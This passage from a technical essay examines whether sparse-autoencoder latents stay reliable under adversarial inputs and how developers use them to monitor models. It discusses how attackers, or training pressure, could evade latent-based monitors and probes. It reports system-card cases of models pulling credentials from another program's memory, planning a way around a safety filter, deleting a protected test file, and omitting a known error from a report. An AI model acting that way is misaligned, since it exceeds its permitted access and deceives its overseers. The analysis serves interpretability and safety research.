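The zeros probably overstate the improvement. They mean that fewer than 25 of 64,000 codes changed. But a stronger attack aimed at FuseLIP's answer, with the same limit of 4/255 per pixel, cut accuracy with one of these tokenizers from 89.6% to 48.8% on ten easy ImageNet classes. Since FuseLIP receives the picture only as codes, the attack must have changed codes in at least 41% of the pictures. The search used for the count most likely stalled on the fine-tuned tokenizers. They are still much steadier than the original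 tokenizer, where the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero.

These are FuseLIP's average accuracies on two classification and two retrieval tests, with the larger tokenizer:

| Largest change per pixel during fine-tuning | No attack | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
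| 12/255 | 68.1% | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 63.5% | 52.6% | 40.6% |

Increasing the training perturbation from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers performance on ordinary pictures by 8.7 points and improves it against the larger attack by only 2.3 points. At 16/255, the tokenizer is mostly losing sensitivity.

The anchor to the original encoder also helps keep the tokenizer useful for other tasks. When the team trained a tokenizer and a classifier together on one task without the anchor, the tokenizer did well on that task, but accuracy on the two retrieval tests, which had been about 70% without an attack, fell to 32% and 15%.

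Applying this method to an SAE would be simple in principle. The new encoder would learn to give attacked activations the same code that the frozen SAE gives the original activation. But that code may no longer be right after the attack. A change of 8/255 per pixel does not alter what a picture shows, but replacing "Depot" with "UITableView" puts a new word in the text. An encoder trained to ignore that swap would learn to leave the new word out of its code. Training only on changes in h no larger than those caused by synonym swaps would reduce this risk. The new encoder would also learn the old one's mistakes. If a latent for "starts with S" failed to activate on "short", the new encoder would learn to repeat that failure more reliably.

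A short search of preprints up to October 2026 found no SAE trained on attacked inputs. The word swaps of Li and colleagues would be a suitable test for one, but the search for replacement tokens would have to be rerun against the new encoder. Tokens chosen for the old encoder might fail only because the encoder had changed.

### A guarantee for sparse inference

Replacing the encoder with sparse coding removes the amortization gap and allows a mathematical guarantee of stability. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, use the optimization problem from the example with three features in a plane, but also allow negative latents. Let D be the dictionary, with unit-length directions v_j, and let r = h − Dz be the reconstruction error. At the solution, |v_j · r| equals λ for every active latent and is at most λ for every inactive one. An inactive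 latent's margin against switching on is therefore λ − |v_j · r|. The encoder gap τ_s is the largest margin that all but s of the latents reach. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, call the same quantity the s-margin.

Sulam and colleagues prove that if τ_s is greater than 2ν, then a change in h of length at most ν changes the code by at most

ν / √(1 − η_s), where η_s ≤ (s − 1)μ

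Here μ is the largest overlap between any two dictionary directions, and η_s measures how much s directions together can distort lengths and must be below 1.

1. The error r is the point nearest to h among all vectors whose dot product with every dictionary direction lies between −λ and λ. These vectors form a convex set, so moving h by ν moves r by at most ν.
2. Each v_j · r then also changes by at most ν, so a latent whose margin exceeds ν stays off. (The condition τ_s > 2ν is stricter than this step needs.)
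3. The reconstruction Dz, which equals h − r, moves by at most ν as well.
4. The old and new codes use only the same s latents. If those directions overlap little, a small movement of the reconstruction requires a small change in the code.

The gap keeps inactive latents off. For active latents to stay on, each must also be stronger than ν / √(1 − η_s), so that the permitted change cannot reduce it to zero. If this holds and s is the number of active latents, the active set stays the same.

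In the earlier example with directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1.3, and λ = 0.1. Sparse coding gives latent 1 a strength of 1.2 and leaves the residual r = (0.1, 0). The dot products of r with the other two directions are 0.05 and −0.05, so both other latents have a margin of 0.05. With one active latent, η_s is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the active set stays the same for any change in h shorter than 0.025. The shortest change that switches on another latent has length about 0.058.

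These margins would be the same if feature 1 had strength 13, because sparse coding would still leave r = (0.1, 0). But in the one-pass encoder, latent 2's false score would grow to 6.5. Overlap does reduce the margin, and latent 2's would be only 0.0015 if its direction were at 10° instead of 60°.

Raising λ widens the margin but makes the encoder less sensitive. With λ = 0.6, the margin in the original example rises to 0.3, but latent 1's strength falls to 0.7, and a feature present alone at strength 0.5 activates no latent. If λ is large enough, every code is empty and the encoder is constant. Sulam and colleagues found the same trade-off in classifiers of handwritten digits, where raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 allowed guarantees against larger perturbations but made the code less expressive.

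For a typical SAE, the overlap bound gives no guarantee. With 64 active latents, (s − 1)μ stays below 1 only if no two directions overlap by more than about 0.016, and 131,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions could barely meet that limit even if they were perfectly packed. In the absorption example, the directions for "short" and "starts with S" overlap by 0.71, so (s − 1)μ exceeds 1 with only three active latents. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on the single largest overlap tend to be too pessimistic, and they also use a tighter bound that adds up a direction's largest overlaps with several others. The exact η_s may be below 1 even when these bounds are not, but computing it for a large dictionary is generally intractable.

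Mehta and Gray's theorems concern changes to the dictionary, not to the activation. One guarantees that the active set stays the same if every active latent is strong enough and every inactive one has enough margin. Another has weaker conditions but applies only if the dictionary changes by at most τ²λ/43. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, that limit is about 0.000006, too small for the theorem to help compare dictionaries from two training runs.

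### Changing the dictionary

Overlap weakens the guarantee, so an obvious remedy is to train dictionaries whose directions overlap less. In their digit experiment, Sulam and colleagues add the penalty α‖I − DᵀD‖² to the training loss. For directions of length one, it equals α times the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs. The penalty cannot reach zero when there are more directions than dimensions. It could also make the dictionary less accurate. If a model represents two related concepts 60° apart, latents at 90° would be steadier but match the model's features less well.

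Another approach changes the dictionary's training text. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace each token with "..." with probability 0.3 before the text enters the language model, then train the SAE on the resulting activations in the usual way. They aim to reduce absorption by separating features that usually occur together.

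They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents each. These SAEs have nested dictionaries, a design that already reduces absorption. The table gives scores without and then with masking. Higher scores are better in every row, so a higher absorption score means less absorption. The probing score measures how well simple classifiers perform using the latents.

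| | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score, Pythia | 86.1 → 88.5 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 97.4 → 98.0 |
| Absorption score, Gemma | 90.8 → 94.6 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Probing, Pythia | 73.5 → 75.6 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| Probing, Gemma | 74.5 → 74.2 | 73.3 → 77.3 | 74.7 → 74.2 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Masking reduced absorption most in the sparsest SAEs, where absorption was highest. Gemma's probing score fell slightly at three of the four settings, so the probing results are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so small differences in either direction may be noise. Explained variance changed by no more than 1.2 points. Masking half of the tokens reduced absorption further in Pythia but lowered explained variance by 2.6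 points.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained probes on the latents and tested them on eight datasets whose text differed from the training text. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the average AUC by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, which narrowed but did not close the gap to probes trained on raw activations.

None of these tests involves an adversary. Random masking may not help much against one, because "..." is a single neutral string, while an attacker can choose the most damaging token in the vocabulary. The training loss also measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the masked activation. It never compares the latents of a masked text with those of the original, so the latents at an unmasked word can change without penalty when its neighbors are masked. An extra term could penalize such changes, though it would have to allow for words whose meaning depends on the missing context.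 Running the same token search on SAEs trained with and without masking would show whether masking already helps.

### Changing the model

If interference inside the model causes some of the fragility, training the model to resist attacks might also make the latents more stable. The evidence so far is mostly that SAEs reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained networks better, as Gorton and Lewis found with ResNet-18. They also found that attacked images activate more latents than clean ones, by a factor of 1.1 after the first layer and between 2 and 4 after the third block. Comparing this ratio between ordinary and robust networks would test stability more directly, but they do not report that comparison.

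*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares two copies of GPT-2 Small that were trained further on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other, the robust copy, partly on attacked embeddings. The attack raised the normal copy's prediction loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36. SAE reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, a difference larger than the variation between three training runs of each SAE. With normalized activations the difference was about 12%, so smaller activations alone don't explain the robust copy's lower error. On a task about which person in a sentence receives something, 1,196 latents were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the normal one.

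The researchers measured reconstruction on unattacked inputs, so better reconstruction does not show that the latents are steadier. A dictionary can reconstruct ordinary activations very well while many latents sit close to their thresholds. Robust training may make h move less under attack, but this helps only if the margins do not shrink in proportion. Researchers could test this by running the same token search on both copies and measuring how far h moves and how many latents switch.

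The training attack was also much smaller than a word swap. It moved each embedding by at most 10% of the average embedding's length, whereas swapping one embedding for another of equal length at right angles to it is a move of 141% of that length. Making the model robust lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.44 on a task that requires choosing a year later than a given one. Only the model's developer has the option of retraining, since an auditor has to interpret the model as it is.

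Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes it, the earlier layers compute an activation h, an adversary adds a limited perturbation to it, and the model learns to give the right output anyway. This mainly teaches the later layers to tolerate changes in h, which should make it harder to change behavior through the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. However, an SAE at the perturbed layer still receives the full perturbation. Its latents could then switch as often as before while the model's behavior changes less, so more of the switches would be false alarms for someone monitoring them.

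## Whether fragile latents can serve as evidence about what a model represents

For now, people who interpret models with SAEs work with latents that a single odd word can switch on or off. A skeptic may conclude that such latents are poor evidence, and the argument runs as follows:

1. An active latent is evidence for a concept only if, on inputs of the kind in question, it is active more often when the concept is present than when it is absent.
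2. An adversary can choose inputs on which this no longer holds.
3. So when an adversary may have chosen the input, the latent's state carries little weight.

The first premise is correct, but a concept can be present in the model's activation without being present in the text, and vice versa. If interference from an added word moves the activation of a business headline toward sport, an active sport latent correctly reflects the activation even though the headline isn't about sport. The argument is therefore stronger against using latents to filter user requests than against using them to study what models represent. An attack misleads the researcher only if it exploits the dictionary or the encoder, and the word-swap experiments don't establish how often this happens.

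The premise also requires only that two rates differ. A latent that is sometimes wrong is still evidence, and the rates determine how strong that evidence is.

### What an active or silent latent is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the concept is present divided by its probability if the concept is absent. Suppose a latent is active in 90% of cases with the concept and 1% of cases without it. An active latent then favors the concept by 90 to 1. If an adversary can activate it in 60% of the cases without the concept, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. If the adversary can keep it inactive in 90% of the cases with the concept, an inactive latent is almost no evidence about whether the concept is present.

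| What the adversary does | Active with the concept | Active without it | An active latent favors | A silent latent favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 1% | presence, 90 to 1 | absence, 9.9 to 1 |
| Triggers the latent | 90% | 60% | presence, 1.5 to 1 | absence, 4 to 1 |
| Suppresses the latent | 10% | 1% | presence, 10 to 1 | absence, 1.1 to 1 |
| Both | 10% | 60% | absence, 6 to 1 | presence, 2.3 to 1 |

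These rates are invented for illustration. Li and colleagues measured similar success rates, but on latents they had selected, so the rates are not estimates for any real monitor.

If 1% of inputs contain the concept, an active latent raises the probability that the concept is present to 48% when there is no adversary, but to only 1.5% when an adversary can trigger the latent. However, each kind of attack mainly makes one of the two readings, active or inactive, less reliable. A user who wants to hide a harmful request has no reason to activate the latent on harmless ones, so the latent is still 10 times as likely to be active on a harmful request as on a harmless one. In the last row, an active latent is evidence against the concept and an inactive one is evidence for it, so an observer who knew the rates could reverse the two readings. To remove all the information, the attacker would have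 to make the latent activate equally often with and without the concept.

The table assumes that the adversary attacks every input. If the adversary tries to trigger the latent on only 10% of the inputs without the concept, the latent is active on about 7% of them, and an active latent still favors the concept by 13 to 1. Attacks meant to hide the concept are more damaging because they occur on the inputs where it is present. Even if attacks are rare overall, half of harmful requests might include one. The latent would then be inactive on half of harmful requests, and an inactive latent would favor harmlessness by only 2 to 1 instead of 9.9 to 1.

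### Users, developers and training

Whether the second premise is true depends on the adversary. A hostile user can change only the input. Li and colleagues suggest that such a user could evade a safety system built on latents, but they did not test this. They write that their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and propose using their attacks to find and filter out unreliable latents. That seems sensible, though a latent that survives one attack may fail under a stronger one.

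A developer with an interest in the result can choose what to report. Suppose it has 1,000 latents with labels such as "caution" or "honesty", and each is active by mistake on 1% of transcripts. On a given transcript, about ten will be active by mistake, and the developer can publish whichever one suits its case. Choosing which latents to report before looking at the transcripts would prevent this, as would giving an outside auditor access to the activations.

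The third adversary can be training itself, which changes a model's weights in whatever way improves its score. If the score penalizes activation of a latent for deception, the model can improve it by deceiving less or by representing deception in directions the latent does not detect. A developer can create similar pressure without a penalty by retraining a model until the latent stops activating. If each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the deception and a 5% chance of only hiding it from the latent, then when the latent stops activating, there is a 20% chance that the deception is still there.

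Anthropic used latents to monitor the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It sometimes fixed training problems that the latents had helped it find, but reports that it never used their activations directly as a training signal. This avoids the most direct form of the pressure, while the indirect form depends on what the developer fixes. Repairing a faulty task that rewards cheating removes a cause of the behavior whether or not the latent works, whereas retraining the model until the latent stops activating relies on the latent being right.

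### Audits on ordinary inputs

The skeptic's objection from attack rates largely doesn't apply when an auditor chooses the inputs, because there is no hostile user. The individual latents that Li and colleagues selected also held steady under synonym swaps. But an auditor still has to know how often each latent is wrong on ordinary text, and the usual scores for labels can hide this.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that averaging label scores over all latents in a dictionary, as researchers usually do, can mislead because some latents are active far more often than others. For example, a dictionary might have 9,900 latents with perfect labels, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 latents with meaningless labels, each active on 20% of tokens. In that dictionary, 99% of the labels are good. But on a typical token, about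 one well-labelled latent is active alongside 20 with meaningless labels, so only about 5% of the labels an auditor sees are good. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

### Many latents together, and linear probes

An attacker who can fool one latent may find it harder to fool a group. Suppose twelve latents, when active, each favor the concept by 1.5 to 1 under attack. If their errors are independent, all twelve being active favors it by 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is stronger evidence than one latent provides without an adversary. But the encoder computes all twelve from the same activation. If every edit that triggers one also triggers the rest, the twelve provide no more evidence than one. The word-swap experiments suggest that latents share errors, since a single token could replace most of the list. Measuring how often latents for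 the same concept fail together would show how much evidence a group adds.

Using a group of latents also requires a rule for combining them, such as a classifier trained on them. Smith and colleagues tested whether such classifiers could detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful even if a jailbreak had disguised it and the model no longer refused.

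They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks absent from training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question. The team expected latents to do well here because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe, which can use every direction in h.

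The results were the opposite. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, while the best single latent could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem is that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of h. A probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower than one trained on h for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower for new ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly, or that it may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

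The team acknowledges that the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. While inspecting latents, they noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this difference and other accidental ones from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Other researchers have since found such patterns without SAEs, by reading the texts that activate a probe most strongly.

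These findings, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior. That distinction seems right, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while the question-mark latent led researchers to a pattern nobody was looking for.

Probes are fallible too, since researchers have evaded several kinds of monitors that read a model's activations. The jailbreaks in the DeepMind experiment were designed to fool the model and not the probe, so an AUROC of 0.999 is little evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who targets it. The skeptic's argument therefore applies to probes as well as latents, but this does not make latents any better as evidence. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same budget against each.

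### What interventions add

A latent's activation only correlates with a concept. Researchers can also change the latent, or steer with its dictionary direction, and see whether the model's behavior changes. These tests provide evidence about the direction's effects and its label that correlation alone does not. But steering bypasses the encoder, so it cannot confirm that the encoder was right to activate the latent on a particular input.

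Setting a latent to zero has a related problem. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, only feature 1 was present, but the encoder also activated latent 2 by mistake, at strength 0.65. Setting latent 2 to zero, with the reconstruction error added back as usual, moves h from (1.3, 0) to about (0.98, −0.56). This may well change the model's behavior, and an analyst could then conclude that feature 2 had been influencing the model, even though the intervention subtracted a feature that was not present.

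Even a correct label may not predict whether steering a latent will make a behaviour more or less common. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to push a signed change to a code repository, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another running program's memory. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. When Anthropic steered against this latent's direction, the model stopped searching for credentials and went about the task by ordinary means. Steering toward it also made the search rarer, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

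An analyst who had tried only the first intervention would have concluded that the latent promotes reckless behavior, whereas the second suggests that it prevents it. Anthropic's explanation is that the direction represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more likely and stronger steering made it less likely, which fits this account. Anthropic also cites as support that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent's were all negative and agitated, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", but the resemblance is weak, since the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. The refusals are better evidence for the label because they mention the risk explicitly.

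### What Anthropic infers from latents

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE latents among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company used them on a larger scale.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It selected latents for a list of concepts fixed in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being evaluated, and added latents that had stood out in earlier investigations. The pipeline sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those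 where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

Reviewing the flagged transcripts is essential because, as with the detector of attacked images, false alarms outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, a latent with the illustrative rates gives about eleven false leads for every real one. The latent still saves a reviewer a lot of work, because they have to read only about 1% of the transcripts. Once someone has read a transcript, the conclusion may no longer depend on the latent. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. The transcript shows the search commands, so the finding would stand even if the latent's label were wrong.

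Anthropic also uses latents to draw conclusions that a transcript alone does not support. In another case, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing so. Anthropic infers that the model represented the step as morally wrong, which is a lot to conclude from one label. A useful control would be to give the model explicit permission to empty the files and see whether the latent is still active.

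Inactive latents can also be evidence. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. It then submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Their later activation makes their earlier inactivity more informative, because it shows that the dictionary has latents for cheating and that they can activate in this kind of session.

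Without such a check, finding no active latent may only mean that the dictionary lacks the right one. Anthropic ran into this problem when the model deleted a test file that it was not supposed to modify. Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe individual activations in words, produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens, but no latent for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned such a latent. If there is only a 50% chance that a dictionary contains the relevant latent, finding none active favors the concept's absence by 1.8 to 1 at the illustrative rates, instead of 9.9 to 1.

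That explanation is plausible, but it makes the two methods' agreement elsewhere weaker evidence. If analysts count an active latent as confirmation and blame the SAE when the latent is missing, no SAE result can count against the verbalizer. A similar problem arose when a safety filter blocked the model from including a dangerous permission in a script. The model planned a way around the block, and latents for secrecy and policy violations were active although the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the circumvention and not a belief that it was wrong. That may be right, but it is a narrower interpretation of the latents than the one given in the case of the emptied files.

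The verbalizer is also not a fully independent source of evidence, because it reads activations from the same model. Anthropic warns that it may invent details, and treats a concept as well supported when the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several token positions. For awareness of being evaluated, Anthropic compared the verbalizer with a probe and found only a weak correlation, then presented four examples that both had flagged. Two unrelated methods that flag 5% and 8% of turns would both flag four turns in every thousand by chance, so a few agreements are weak evidence. A control on ordinary use is more persuasive. The verbalizer indicated unspoken awareness of evaluation in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, which suggests that false positives are rare there.

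Later system cards still draw conclusions about what the models represent. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes from interpretability analyses that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on verbal descriptions of activations instead of SAE latents in its section on the model's internals. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where these descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

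While auditing expenses, Claude Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The activation descriptions could be wrong for many of the same reasons as a latent's label, and an attacker might be able to manipulate them too. The missing note is firmer evidence that something went wrong, because anyone can find it by comparing the model's reasoning with its report.
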